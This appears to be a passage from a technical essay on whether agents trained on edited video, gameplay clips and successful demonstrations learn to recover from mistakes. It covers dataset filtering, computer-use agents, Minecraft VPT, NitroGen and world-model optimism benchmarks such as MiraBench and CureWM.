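The indirect effect may be worse, because removing a pause from the middle of a clip splits the clip in two, and each part must again be longer than ten seconds to be kept. Suppose the woman backs the screw out for eight seconds, looks at the hole for four, works the plug loose for nine and then stops again to look. The software deletes the pauses for being still and the work between them for being too short, so the whole recovery disappears. It also ends a clip when the hands are out of view for more than two seconds, as they would be if she reached into a toolbox for a fatter plug. Stop-and-start work is more likely to trigger these rules than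 fluent work, so the filters probably remove recoveries at a higher rate than ordinary action, though nobody has measured this.

The clips that survive have a median length of 19 seconds, and 7.6% last more than a minute. A 19-second clip is long enough to show a person dropping a screw and picking it up, but rarely long enough to show them discovering that a plug is the wrong size and replacing it.

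HowTo100M, an older dataset that Antoine Miech and colleagues published in 2019, filters out much less. It contains narrated how-to videos on about 23,000 tasks. Pan and colleagues count 134,472 hours in 136.6 million clips, or about 3.5 seconds per clip. Its builders didn't filter for viewpoint or steady hand movement, so the dataset is more likely to keep fumbles that video creators left in, along with a lot of talking.

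### Why builders trim

Dataset builders have good reason to remove cuts from training data. *Sekai2* (He, Peng and colleagues, 2026) presents 2,826 hours of walking, driving and drone footage for training world models. The researchers split videos at every edit and discard a margin on either side, because a model might otherwise learn the jump as a physical event. A world model trained across the cut in the bracket tutorial could learn that loose screws tighten by themselves.

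He and colleagues treat stillness differently from Pan and colleagues. Their motion filter would have removed every clip with little movement, so they put the ones that passed all the other checks into a separate low-motion group, which makes up 7% of the newly collected clips. Little movement in a street scene differs from a hesitating hand, but someone building a hands-on video dataset could use the same solution. With pauses in their own labelled group, developers could leave them out when training a policy and still use them to study hesitation.

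The argument for removing irregular movement comes from robot demonstrations. In *CogACT2*, Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026) combined eight public robot datasets and found many redundant or irregular motions, which they consider unhelpful or even harmful to learn from. Their software removes sudden jumps in the arm's speed or rotation, gaps of a second or more in the timestamps, long still periods, and the arm's final return to its starting position. It protects key events when it looks for still frames, so a gripper closing while the arm is at rest, for example, need not count as idle time.

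For behaviour cloning the argument is strong, since the policy would copy a sensor glitch as readily as a good grasp. The risk is that an operator who lunges to catch a slipping cup may also produce a sudden jump in speed. Liang and colleagues are cleaning recordings that contain the robot's actual commands, where a jump is often an error in the data. Hand movements estimated from web video contain many more such errors, which strengthens the case for trimming them but also makes it harder to tell a tracking error from a real lunge. (Experiments with demonstrations of mixed quality give a more direct answer on how much poor examples hurt.)

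How much a short clip's omissions matter also depends on how the developer uses it. *RoboTok* (Qian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses segments of only four to eight seconds, with no cuts, an almost motionless camera and hands visible in at least half of the sampled frames. Given a clip of somebody turning a bottle cap, the system finds ten others with similar hand movements and converts them into poses for a robot hand. The robot learns by trial and error in simulation rather than by cloning these poses, but it earns extra reward for keeping its hand close to them.

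With that guidance, the simulated hand turned bottle caps of a familiar kind in 77% of attempts and slid levers in 79%. Without any clips it managed less than 1% in both tasks, and with randomly chosen clips it managed 0.2% and 17%, respectively. A clip of this length can't show much of a recovery, but it doesn't need to, because the robot makes its own mistakes while practicing. This weakens the second link in the chain, that recoveries missing from the video will also be missing from the agent. But the scores count completed tasks, so they don't measure how well the hand recovers after a slip.

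### Agents that learn to use a computer from tutorials

Screen recordings avoid the embodiment gap, since an agent can make the same clicks and key presses as a person. For *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gathered about 55,000 screen recordings from YouTube, roughly 70% of them tutorials. Their filter kept passages of at least six seconds in which a mouse cursor was visible in 80% of the frames. About 7,400 of 10,000 hours survived, a far larger share than in ZEGO. The comparison is rough because a visible cursor may be idle and the filter doesn't look for cuts.

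An inverse dynamics model then turned the video into actions in two stages. The first identified when each action happened and its type, and the second identified details such as where a click landed or what the person typed. A language model wrote a short first-person explanation of each step, using the screen before and after the action and the speech around it. This produced 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos, an average of 39 per video.

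The conversion removes some things that the creator and the filter had left in. The list of action types has no entry for waiting, so a ten-second pause to look at the screen leaves no step of its own. Corrections may also be lost, because people often undo a mistake with a key such as Escape or a combination such as Ctrl+Z, and in a test on separate recordings the detector found only 8% of key presses, compared with 76% of clicks. Keys still account for 9% of the steps in the final dataset, so the loss there may be smaller. The language model must also write an intention for every action, so it may invent a good reason for a click that was a mistake.

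Lu and colleagues trained a general model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, first on these steps and then on a smaller set of clean human demonstrations. They compared it with a copy trained only on the demonstrations. Their main test was OSWorld-Verified, a set of tasks on a live Linux desktop, with a limit of 20 steps per task. The copy completed 9.3% of the tasks, and the model also trained on tutorials completed 14.1%. Using half of the tutorial data gave an intermediate result. Training on edited tutorials therefore improved the agent considerably, despite what the tutorials leave out.

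Lu and colleagues also raised the limit from 20 steps to 50. The copy didn't improve, but the success rate of the model trained on tutorials rose to 15.8%. They conclude that long videos taught it to persist through failures and correct its errors. The evidence for this is thin, because the model solved 49, 51 and 53 tasks in its three runs with 20 steps, and 57 in its only run with 50. The four to eight extra tasks could be partly luck, and some tasks may need more than 20 steps even when nothing goes wrong.

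However, the model trained on tutorials was worse than the copy at recognising when a task was finished and stopping. In their test on recorded tasks, it got this right 24% of the time, compared with 59% for the copy. The steps taken from the videos include no "stop" action, which may explain the drop. An agent that often misses the end of a task may also be poor at judging whether its last step worked, and it will take extra steps even when it has nothing to correct.

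Later projects used more video or better labels. *Watch and Learn* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2025) labeled 53,125 tutorials with an inverse dynamics model that includes waiting among its actions. The software compares screenshots taken one second apart and removes segments that are zoomed, cropped or blurred by a transition. A hard cut between two sharp screens would probably pass this filter and get a wrong label. Even so, training on the labeled videos raised one agent's score on OSWorld-Verified from 27.3% to 31.1%. Training on the same videos with less accurate labels from another system lowered the score to 23.8%, so wrong labels can make training on tutorials worse than not using them.

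Song and colleagues also gave existing agents converted tutorials as examples to follow during a task, which raised their success rates by 1.6 to 3 percentage points. (*Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* (2025) takes a similar approach.) In one of their illustrations, an agent without a tutorial opens the wrong submenu and never recovers, while an agent with a tutorial finishes the task because it never opens that submenu. Avoiding errors is useful, but the results count only completed tasks, so an agent could improve this way without getting any better at recovering.

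The largest of these datasets probably selects more strongly for polish. *Video2GUI* (Xiong, Gu et al., 2026) started from the titles and descriptions of 500 million YouTube videos and kept 4.16 million, or about 300,000 hours. A model chose them by scoring the first minute of each for relevance, clear instruction and recording quality. A creator who gets lost in a menu and talks through the problem would presumably score lower for clarity than one who had rehearsed. Training on this data made two models 13 to 26 percentage points better at finding the right button or field on a screen, and the paper also reports gains on tests of complete tasks.

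### A direct test of recovery on a computer

Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, measured how well computer-use agents recover from errors, which the tutorial projects had only inferred. They had experts find the action that caused each failure in a set of failed agent runs and correct any unrelated mistakes before it. Each test replays a run up to and including the bad action, and in some versions one, three or five steps beyond it. A new agent then takes over, with the earlier steps in its history as if it had performed them itself. The test records whether the agent notices the error immediately and whether it eventually completes the task.

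OpenCUA-7B, an agent trained on human demonstrations, completed 41% of tasks when it took over immediately after the mistake and 19% when it took over five steps later. Qwen3-VL-Plus, one of the strongest agents in the test, fell from 55% to 34%. It noticed the error in about two-thirds of cases. Newer agents would probably score higher. The decline with each extra step resembles compounding error, although Bu and colleagues suggest that both the misleading history and the distance from the goal may contribute.

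They also compared the agents' errors with those in three training datasets. One was AgentTrek, which was built by recording an agent as it followed written web tutorials. The errors in the training data were mostly slips in carrying out an action, or mistakes typical of people, and they were visible at once. The agents more often misjudged what was on the screen or how much of the task they had done, and the consequences might not show until several steps later. These planning and progress errors were also much harder to recover from. If tutorial videos resemble these datasets, restoring every mistake that their creators cut would still leave out many of the situations in which agents get stuck.

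Nobody appears to have run this test on the same agent with and without training on tutorial video, so it remains unknown whether tutorials make an agent better or worse at recovering.

Bu and colleagues produced the missing recoveries with software that lets an agent attempt a task several times, restores a failed attempt at the point of error, and has a model finish the task using advice drawn from the other attempts. The new agent trains only on the correct steps, with the mistake left in its history, so it can learn to respond to the error without learning to make it. The 7B version held up modestly better than two similar agents when takeover was delayed. Its success fell by 39% between the earliest and latest takeover, compared with 53% for OpenCUA-7B and 41% for another agent of similar size.

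Mu, Weng and colleagues (2026) faced the same gap when training an AI video editor in *WeVisCut*, since a finished video doesn't include the commands, intermediate files or failed attempts behind it. Their software infers a shot plan from each of 3,750 finished videos, carries it out with real editing tools, and records what goes wrong and how it is fixed. The original editors' failures are lost, so the resulting 134,771 training examples contain the software's failures instead. Both methods require restoring a computer to an earlier state and trying again, which someone building a dataset from videos of kitchens or crumbling walls cannot do.

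## Game video: whole sessions and highlight clips

Learning from video should be easier in games than in kitchens. An agent can press the same buttons as a player, so there is no embodiment gap. Many people also publish an hour or more of play at a time. If a Minecraft player falls into lava and the recording keeps running, the video also shows them starting again with nothing. Other game footage comes in short highlight clips, which players save because something dramatic happened. The video in this section ranges from long sessions to edited tutorials and clips of a few seconds, and nearly all of it shows people playing.

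### How OpenAI chose its Minecraft video

In Minecraft's survival mode, a player starts with nothing and makes better and better tools. They hit a tree until it yields logs, turn the logs into planks and the planks into a crafting table, then make pickaxes of wood, stone, iron and finally diamond. Many people have published videos of this, but the videos rarely show which keys the player pressed.

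OpenAI dealt with this by paying contractors $20 an hour to play while software logged their key presses and mouse movements. In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which predicted the player's actions from 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds, of video at a time. On recordings kept back for testing, it predicted key presses with 90.6% accuracy and mouse movements even more accurately. The researchers used it to label about 70,000 hours of internet video, then trained a policy on the labelled video by behaviour cloning.

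The researchers did not favour full sessions over tutorials in their search. About half of the 29 search terms in the paper's appendix are for tutorials, such as "minecraft survival for dummies" and "ultimate minecraft starter guide". Most of the others are for ordinary play, including let's plays (series in which somebody plays and comments) and longplays (long recordings of a game). The researchers also rejected any video whose title or description contained one of 15 banned terms, but only one of these, "timelapse", concerns how a video was edited.

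Baker and colleagues then filtered the search results from about 270,000 hours down to 70,000 hours of "clean" footage, meaning survival mode with no logo, webcam picture or other overlay on the screen. Their software checked three frames per second, dropped any video in which fewer than 80% of the frames were clean, and kept clean stretches of at least five seconds from the rest. This may have favoured plainer recordings a little, since polished videos tend to have more graphics. But the filter did not detect cuts, so an edited video could jump from a dying character to one in full armour and still pass as continuous play, with a wrong action label at the cut. OpenAI therefore trained VPT on a mixture of sessions and tutorials in unknown proportions.

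The researchers also deleted every frame in which the player did nothing. Such frames make up 35% of human play, because people wait for things to finish, pause between actions or step away. Early clones trained with these frames were often idle more than 95% of the time, much like the robot arms that never start. A later test suggested that deleting only runs of three or more idle frames worked slightly better, but OpenAI had already trained its largest models. Three frames last 0.15 seconds, so either rule removes nearly all hesitation, even from a complete session.

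### From crafting tables to diamonds

Baker and colleagues had the cloned policy play 2,500 one-hour games. It chopped down trees, swam, hunted animals and climbed by jumping and placing blocks beneath itself. A proficient player needs about 50 seconds to make a crafting table from scratch. The policy made about one every five hours, while the contractors made more than five per hour. The policy got no further in the sequence of tools.

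The researchers then continued the cloning separately on two narrower datasets: the first five minutes of web videos that seemed to begin in a new world, and recordings of contractors who had ten minutes to build a basic house. According to OpenAI, the policy trained on the house-building recordings sometimes built a rudimentary shelter.

Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives rewards and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned them. In each game, the agent had ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe and received a reward for each item along the way. It played about 1.4 million games, or about 230,000 hours, more than three times the length of the video.

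| Training | Amount of data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning on web video | 70,000 hours | 0.19 crafting tables per hour, against 5.44 for contractors |
| Further cloning on early-game web video | 3,000 hours | 5.5 times as much crafting, no new skills |
| Further cloning on contractors building houses | 420 hours | 59 times as much crafting, plus wooden and stone tools |
| Early-game cloning, then reinforcement learning | 1.4 million games | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of games, diamonds in almost 20%, diamond pickaxe in 2.5% |

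People who had the same goal made an iron pickaxe in 57% of their games, found diamonds in 15% and made a diamond pickaxe in 12%. The trained agent was therefore better than people at the intermediate steps but worse at the last one. It was also smaller than the model in the first three rows, because reinforcement learning at full size would have taken too much compute.

### Does the gap come from missing recoveries?

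In reinforcement learning, the agent learns from situations that it got itself into, so the large improvement could mean that the clone had failed because it lacked examples of recovery. Its errors had many chances to compound, since it took 72,000 actions in each hour-long game. But the clone had other weaknesses, and some of them explain the results at least as well.

One explanation is that the model had no goal. It learned to do whatever people in Minecraft videos tend to do next, and it could not be told to make tools. A player who wanders off to look at a village has not failed at anything, but an agent that copies the wandering will make fewer crafting tables. The contractors building houses all had the same aim, and cloning their play raised crafting 59-fold without any training on the agent's own games.

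The house-building data were raw recordings, so nobody had cut the contractors' mistakes, and the early-game web videos produced a much smaller gain. Missing recoveries in the web videos might explain the difference. However, the contractors' recordings also had exact action labels and came from the same version of the game as the test, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of editing.

Baker and colleagues also tried to give the clone a goal through language. They trained a version on 17,000 hours of captioned video so that it could connect players' words with their actions. It collected more seeds when they gave it the sentence "I'm going to collect seeds", but sentences about crafting a particular tool had no significant effect. We therefore learn little from this experiment about how a clone with a clear goal would have played.

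Label noise is probably a smaller part of the explanation. The inverse dynamics model got roughly one key press in ten wrong on the contractors' play, and perhaps more on web video. But when the researchers trained it on different amounts of contractor data and cloned a new policy from each set of labels, the policies gained little or nothing once it had about 100 hours. Cleaner labels should have kept helping if wrong ones were the main obstacle. (They ran this test only on the early-game videos, to save computing power.)

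The clone's short memory may also have hurt it. A player who dies in Minecraft needs to remember where they dropped their tools, but the clone processed the game in short stretches and kept only some information from earlier ones. However, the agent that found diamonds had the same basic design, so memory can't explain much of the difference between them.

The clone may also have relied on the wrong parts of the picture. Before any further training, the smallest of three model sizes made more tools than the largest, but the order reversed after training on house-building. Baker and colleagues suspect that the larger models had fit the look of web video too closely. A related fault is causal confusion, in which a policy learns to act on something that accompanies the right action but doesn't call for it. A standard example is a driving policy that learns to brake when it sees the car's own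 brake lights. A clone with this fault can go wrong even in situations that the videos cover well. *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning* (2026), which presents an open game-playing model, finds that larger models trained on more data show less causal confusion.

Reinforcement learning also depended heavily on what the agent had already learned from video. An agent that started from random behaviour never learned to gather logs reliably, because a single log takes 60 attack commands in a row. One that started from the original clone learned to mine iron ore and build furnaces, but never smelted the iron. Baker and colleagues think the clone smelted so rarely, even when it had everything it needed, that there was almost nothing to reward. Only the agent that had first trained on early-game videos obtained diamonds.

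That agent also needed a penalty for straying too far from the cloned policy. Without the penalty, it learned to make crafting tables and then stopped improving, probably because it forgot the later skills before it needed them. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning therefore came from drawing on skills already in the footage, mostly ordinary steps towards a pickaxe.

Full sessions might be most useful for teaching long recoveries. An agent that walks into a wall will eventually turn around by chance, and reinforcement learning can strengthen that behavior without any example. Getting back to dropped tools after dying deep underground takes a long series of correct actions, which an agent is unlikely to find by luck.

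VPT's tests could have provided some evidence on this, because the game continued after the agent died. The agent reappeared near the start without its possessions, as a human player would. But the published results count the items it collected per game, so they don't show how often it died or what it did afterwards.

### NitroGen's long videos and short memory

NVIDIA's *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) gets its action labels from videos in which players display a picture of their game controller in a corner, with each button lighting up as they press it. The researchers trained software to read these pictures and gathered 71,000 hours of video from 818 creators. The software read buttons correctly in 96% of frames and was somewhat less accurate with joysticks.

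The videos last an hour and fifty minutes on average, so they probably include many failures and the retries that followed. However, the controller display first became popular with speedrunners, who compete to finish a game as fast as possible. A speedrunner who uploads only their best run leaves out the ruined ones, while a livestream of a whole evening's attempts would include them. Magne and colleagues tried to cover casual players as well as experts, but they don't count failures or separate single runs from evenings of practice.

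They also discarded 45% of the footage, keeping a stretch of video only if the player was pressing a button or moving a joystick in at least half of it. As in VPT, they did this because a model trained on all the footage too often did nothing. But the rule also removes active moments that fall within mostly idle stretches. If a player dies, waits for the level to reload and studies the jump before trying again, the software may delete the whole stretch.

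NitroGen then cloned the play in the remaining 40,000 hours, which cover more than 1,000 games. It chooses its next 16 actions from a single image, because Magne and colleagues found no benefit in showing it more of the past. One image is often enough in a fight, where it shows what to dodge. But when the agent has missed the same jump four times, it gets much the same image on the fifth attempt and has no record of the misses. It may do something different by chance, but it can't change its approach in response to the failures. Restoring every failed attempt to the footage would not be enough to teach this kind of agent to adjust after a failure.

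The researchers tested NitroGen on 30 tasks in ten games, with five attempts per task. It completed a reasonable share of them without game-specific training, and did about equally well on fixed levels, which it might have memorised, and randomly generated ones. The researchers call the policy robust, but their scores count only completed tasks and don't measure recovery.

Magne and colleagues also trained the model further on a game left out of the original data. With 30 hours of play from a 3D action game, the pretrained model completed 52% more combat tasks than a new model trained on the same 30 hours. The gain was 25% for navigation tasks and only 5% for tasks specific to that game. This further training used only cloning, and the researchers leave reinforcement learning to future work, so NitroGen has no reinforcement learning result to compare with VPT's diamonds.

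One of their technical checks shows how small errors add up. They recorded people playing for five minutes in parts of games where nothing should depend on chance, then replayed the same inputs from the same starting position. The replays began to look different from the originals after about one minute in games with continuous controls and about three minutes in games that use only buttons. Even a perfect copy of a player's inputs soon stops reproducing the run, so an agent has to keep adjusting to the current state of the game.

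### The case for extreme moments

People use Medal to share short clips of their gameplay. According to GamesBeat's *General Intuition raises $320M at $2.3B valuation for AI frontier models*, it has more than 17 million monthly users. Its sister company, General Intuition, uses the clips to train agents and world models. The clips come with a record of the player's actions, so the company doesn't have to infer those actions as OpenAI did.

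Pim de Witte, the chief executive of General Intuition, argues that players tend to upload their very good and very bad moments, and that this helps training. Most play is repetitive, and an agent needs examples of rare events that ordinary footage hardly contains. Takahashi (2026) reports in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation* that de Witte said the company sees more simulated accidents each day than happen in the whole United States, and that its data produces agents and world models "capable of handling hard to predict events". Medal expects three billion uploads a year, or about eight million a day, so the claim about accidents is plausible.

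De Witte also has a large financial interest in people believing that highlight clips make good training data. Dina (2026) reports in *General Intuition raising $300M for AI trained on gaming data* that OpenAI once offered $500 million for Medal's data and that Medal turned it down. General Intuition has since reached a valuation of $6.2 billion.

GamesBeat asked de Witte whether the data was skewed because players upload only their victories. He called this a shallow criticism and replied that the company had access to all sorts of data, including players' actions. He added that it was better to start with a very large dataset and work forward than to start with a small one. But he didn't say how many clips show a failure, and having the players' actions doesn't change which moments they chose to save. The World Economic Forum's *General Intuition*, a profile of the company, describes each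 clip as a "unique, action-packed highlight", which could mean a spectacular crash as well as a win.

### Where the clip stops

Even if de Witte is right that Medal holds as many failures as successes, its clips may end too early to show what players did after a failure. A clip that ends as a car hits a barrier is still useful for training a world model, but training a policy also requires footage of what the driver did next.

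Clipping software commonly runs in the background and saves the last stretch of play when the player presses a key. People press it just after something worth keeping, so the clip contains the build-up and ends soon after the event. A clip of a crash therefore shows the mistake but leaves out most of the aftermath. In a narrow escape, the recovery is the event, so if a driver catches a skid at the last corner, the clip will probably show both the skid and the recovery.

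This kind of selection should therefore preserve spectacular recoveries and lose routine ones, since players are unlikely to save a clip of walking into a door frame and stepping round it. Yet an agent needs the routine recoveries far more often, because they stop small errors from becoming large ones. Clips of escapes also mostly show the players who succeeded, and many others who tried the same manoeuvre will have crashed.

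Some disasters in games have no recovery to record. After a bad crash, a racing game may simply put the car back on the track, which doesn't happen on a road. Players also take risks that they would avoid in a real car, because crashing costs them nothing. Footage of their accidents may be a poor guide to how careful drivers get into trouble, although the skid itself could look much the same. (Researchers have also collected videos of real accidents, which have some of these problems and others of their own.)

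De Witte's point about starting with a very large dataset is harder to dismiss. Three billion uploads a year from 17 million users is about one clip per person every two days. If each clip lasts 30 seconds and each user plays for an hour a day, users upload about 0.4% of their play. Clips of that length would still total 25 million hours a year, roughly 600 times NitroGen's training data. Even if recoveries were a hundred times rarer per hour in the clips than in NitroGen's data, Medal would collect more of them in a year than NitroGen's entire dataset contains.

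The company would first have to find the recoveries. If it cloned a policy from all the clips, the training data would contain recoveries in the proportion in which players upload them, so ordinary corrections could remain scarce however many clips there were. The recorded actions might help locate them, for example through sudden braking followed by normal driving. Selecting such moments would give the policy more examples of saves, but whatever happened after a clip ended would still be missing.

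### What General Intuition has published

The most direct test would be to train one agent on highlight clips and another on the same number of hours from whole sessions, then start both from the same failed states. General Intuition doesn't appear to have published such a test. De Witte told GamesBeat that General Intuition's models had transferred to real robots much faster than expected, but gave no success rates.

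General Intuition's technical report *MIRA* (Hu, Volhejn and colleagues, July 2026) describes a world model of Rocket League, a game in which cars play football. General Intuition built the model with the research laboratory Kyutai and the game's publisher, Epic Games, and trained it on 10,000 hours of matches between bots. The published dataset, General Intuition and Kyutai's *Rocket Science*, contains no human play, so the project can't show whether a human habit of saving extreme moments helps or hurts.

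MIRA shows that a model trained on short clips can still make long predictions. It generates the views of all four players as they steer, and its video quality stayed steady over the five minutes the researchers measured. A world model has its own form of compounding error because it builds each new frame on earlier predictions. Hu and colleagues added noise to the frames during training, so the model learned to continue from imperfect ones. DART adds noise to an expert's commands for a similar purpose. MIRA keeps the simulated match coherent, but the researchers do not claim in the abstract that an agent learned to recover inside it.

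General Intuition is also gathering data beyond the clips by paying people, through a platform called Nerve, to play games, operate robots remotely in simulation and the real world, and give feedback on its models. If that feedback includes corrections of the models' own mistakes, it would provide on-policy data.

The Robot Report's *General Intuition raises $320M to use video game data to train robots* (2026) describes another plan, which is to train agents inside world models. An agent could then crash as often as it needed to and keep practising past the point where a player's clip would have stopped. This works only if the world model predicts the crash correctly, even when the agent does something that no player in the footage tried.

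## World models that predict success for failing actions

An agent can practise recovering inside a world model only if the model simulates failures. Suppose a robot practises the bracket job in a model trained on tidy footage. It picks a plug that is too small, but the model generates a video of the screw tightening anyway. The robot never sees the plug spin, so it can't learn to replace it. Two studies from 2026 found that robot world models often make this kind of mistake. Most of the models they tested were trained in their final stage on largely successful robot demonstrations, so the evidence concerns success-heavy robot data more than edited video.

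### Why the action may make little difference

A world model can draw on the starting scene, the action, or both. If nearly every training video that opens with a gripper above a cup ends with the cup in the air, the scene alone is a good guide to the ending. Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *MiraBench*, describe the prediction as a product of two factors:

p(video | scene, action) ∝ p_prior(video | scene) × p_residual(video | scene, action)

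The prior describes what usually happens from that scene, and the residual describes how the action changes it. Suppose the prior odds of success are 99 to 1, and a loose grip divides them by 20. The odds are still about 5 to 1, so the model predicts a lifted cup 83% of the time. Yang and colleagues call this optimism bias.

*World Models Dream of Success* adds an argument that doesn't depend on failures being rare. Suppose each situation x in the training data comes with only one action, π(x). Take any predictor f(x, a) that fits the data, and define h(x) = f(x, π(x)), which depends on the situation alone. Since h matches f on every training example, it has the same training error, and nothing in the data favours the model that uses the action. Adding failures from other situations doesn't change this.

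When one action succeeds and another fails from the same situation, a model h that ignores the action must give both the same probability of success. Its best choice is one half, which gives a logarithmic loss of 2 log 2, or about 1.39, per pair. A model that uses the action can bring that loss close to zero. Without such pairs, a model can fit the data while ignoring the action, though a trained network may still learn the action's effect from related situations.

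An optimistic model causes trouble wherever developers rely on its predictions:

- **Planning:** a robot can imagine several movements and carry out the one with the best predicted outcome. If they all seem to succeed, the choice is arbitrary.
- **Policy evaluation:** a developer can estimate how good a policy is by running it inside the model. Policies that really succeed 40% and 90% of the time might both look nearly perfect.
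- **Synthetic data:** a model can generate extra training videos from a list of actions. A loose grip paired with a video of a lifted cup teaches a policy that the loose grip was right, which is worse than having no example of it.

### MiraBench's altered actions

Yang and colleagues published MiraBench in May 2026 and used it to test 12 versions of existing models. They start from a successful sequence of robot commands and alter it in one of six ways. They can halve the hand commands to weaken the grip, open the hand partway through the carry, or run the hand's movements ahead of the arm's by a quarter of the episode. They can also make both arms wobble during contact, bend the wrists by 0.8 radians (about 46 degrees), or enlarge the arm's approach movement by 30%. For the models that take text instead of motor commands, the instruction describes the fault, such as the robot gripping an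 apple with only 0.1 newtons of force.

Each model generates one video for the original action and one for the altered action, both from the same first image. A separate AI model then compares seven pairs of frames from near the end of the videos. If it finds the object in much the same place or state in most pairs, the test counts as optimism. The model's failure preservation score is the share of tests that do not count as optimism.

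| Model | Normal tasks completed | Failures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| DreamDojo, 2 billion parameters | 14% | 49% |
| The same, after training on a GR-1 humanoid robot | 92% | 23% |
| DreamDojo, 14 billion parameters | 18% | 13% |
| The same, after training on a GR-1 humanoid robot | 92% | 13% |
| Wan 2.1 | 58% | 87% |
| Wan 2.2 | 92% | 56% |
| Kling 3.0 Omni | 100% | 36% |

Further training on successful robot demonstrations made the smaller DreamDojo model far better at normal tasks but halved its failure preservation. The larger model was no better at preserving failures. After the same robot training, it showed much the same outcome for 87% of the altered actions.

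These scores are only a rough measure of optimism because the judge checks whether two videos match, not whether the second one shows success. If a robot jitters in place in both videos, the model counts as optimistic although neither video shows a completed task. When people reviewed DreamDojo videos of normal tasks, they found this jittering in two-thirds of the failures. Inactivity may therefore explain the larger model's low score before its robot training.

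Poor models can also score too well. Yang and colleagues describe a Wan 2.1 clip in which even the normal task failed, so the altered version had no success to repeat. For Happy Horse, another text-based model, the judge flagged only a third of the clips that people had marked as biased. The human ratings are also inconsistent. The paper lists Wan 2.1's bias rate as 50% in one table and 3.4% in another. MiraBench is good evidence that optimism is common, but its ranking of the models deserves little weight.

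In one example, the instruction describes a robot that grasps a milk carton and "attempts to lift the carton but failed." Wan 2.2 generated a clean lift, and the carton looked intact in all 16 frames that the judge checked. Wan 2.2 learned from internet video and had no robot training, so robot demonstrations can't explain the error. It may have learned that people who reach for a carton generally lift it. It may also have handled the sentence badly, since most of the words describe reaching and lifting and only the last two mention failure. One clip isn't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

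### Running the altered actions for real

MiraBench assumes that its altered actions would fail, but nobody ran them to check. *World Models Dream of Success*, published in October 2026, introduces a method called CureWM that does run them:

1. Take a successful demonstration and divide it into approach, grasp, carry and place.
2. Alter the actions from a chosen moment onwards, using MiraBench's six kinds of fault at several strengths. Leave everything before that moment unchanged.
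3. Run each altered sequence from the same starting position, in a simulator or on a robot, and record the video and the true outcome.
4. Train the existing world model further on its original data plus these recordings, including the ones that succeeded. Keep its design and training objective as they were.

In the main simulated test, 1,196 of 1,680 altered action sequences still completed the task, and even at the strongest setting more than half did. Some of the "optimism" that MiraBench counted may therefore have been correct prediction. The comparison is loose, because MiraBench used different robots and the faults may have differed in size. On a real robot arm, however, three of the four kinds of fault that CureWM tested caused failure every time.

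Most of the simulated tests used Cosmos Policy, a model that predicts a robot's actions, the images that will follow, and a value V between 0 and 1 for how well things are going. The researchers measured two things:

- **Value optimism** is the share of failing sequences to which the model gives a value above 0.5.
- **The success-failure gap** is the average of V(x, a⁺) − V(x, a⁻), where a⁺ is an action sequence that succeeds from situation x and a⁻ is one that fails from it.

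A model could lower its optimism by giving everything a low value, so the gap matters more. The researchers also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher value than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. A false alarm is a successful sequence with a value of 0.5 or less.

They tested CureWM on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks in four groups. The altered demonstrations used for training came only from one group, LIBERO-Goal. They trained the comparison model for the same number of steps on the official data alone.

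| Task group | Value optimism | AUROC | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Goal | 80% → 30% | 0.495 → 0.743 | 31% → 38% |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 64% → 48% | 0.522 → 0.629 | 36% → 35% |
| LIBERO-Object | 54% → 37% | 0.466 → 0.587 | 57% → 59% |
| LIBERO-10 | 2.5% → 2.5% | 0.483 → 0.493 | 99.1% → 99.4% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the average value of failing sequences fell from 0.60 to 0.30, while that of successful ones fell only from 0.61 to 0.58. The gap grew from 0.003 to 0.282, so the model got better at distinguishing the two. Optimism was 38%, 41% and 43% in three more training runs, so the headline figure of 30% is the best of the four runs.

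Most of the extra false alarms came from tilted wrists. Among sequences in which a tilt did no harm, the share that the model predicted would fail rose from 35% to 68%. It seems to have learned to associate tilted wrists with failure without learning which tilts cause it. Its predictions for wobbling arms did not improve, and nearly all of its gains came from weak grips, early releases and tilts.

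Low optimism can be misleading, as LIBERO-10 shows. The model gave almost every sequence a low value, so it was hardly ever optimistic about a failure but raised a false alarm on nearly every success. These tasks are long, and Cosmos Policy's training reduces the value of a success by 1% for each remaining step. An action on course to succeed 70 steps later would have a value just under 0.5, which may explain the false alarms. The discount doesn't explain the AUROC close to 0.5, which means that the model couldn't separate successes from failures at any threshold.

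### Keeping failures in the data is not enough

Including failed attempts in the training data does not always fix optimism. The official LIBERO data contained 300 failed attempts among 2,000 recordings, but the model trained on it still couldn't distinguish success from failure on LIBERO-Goal. Repeating those failures more often in training reduced optimism by only about one percentage point.

The researchers then compared new failures from two sources. They ran the released policy 8,000 times and collected 238 failures. They trained one model on 140 of these and another on 140 failures from altered demonstrations. Both models had the same number of failures per task, the same successful recordings and the same length of training. The success-failure gap was 0.014 with the policy's own failures and 0.124 with the altered demonstrations. Training on the policy's own failures lowered the values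 of good and bad actions almost equally, so the predictions became more pessimistic but hardly more accurate.

One possible reason is the lack of matched pairs. An altered demonstration is identical to the original until the moment of change, so a different outcome points to the altered action. None of the policy's failures could be paired with a success that began with exactly the same action. They also all ran until the time limit, so their length doesn't show when the attempt went wrong.

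However, the test favoured the altered demonstrations, because the researchers had made all 484 test failures by altering demonstrations in the same way. A test on the policy's own failures might have given a different result. The finding also does not contradict the case for on-policy data in DAgger, where an expert supplies the right action for each situation the learner reaches. A failed attempt alone does not include a better action.

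Recording the true outcomes mattered. When the researchers labelled every altered sequence as a failure, including the ones that had worked, the gap was 0.103 instead of 0.282.

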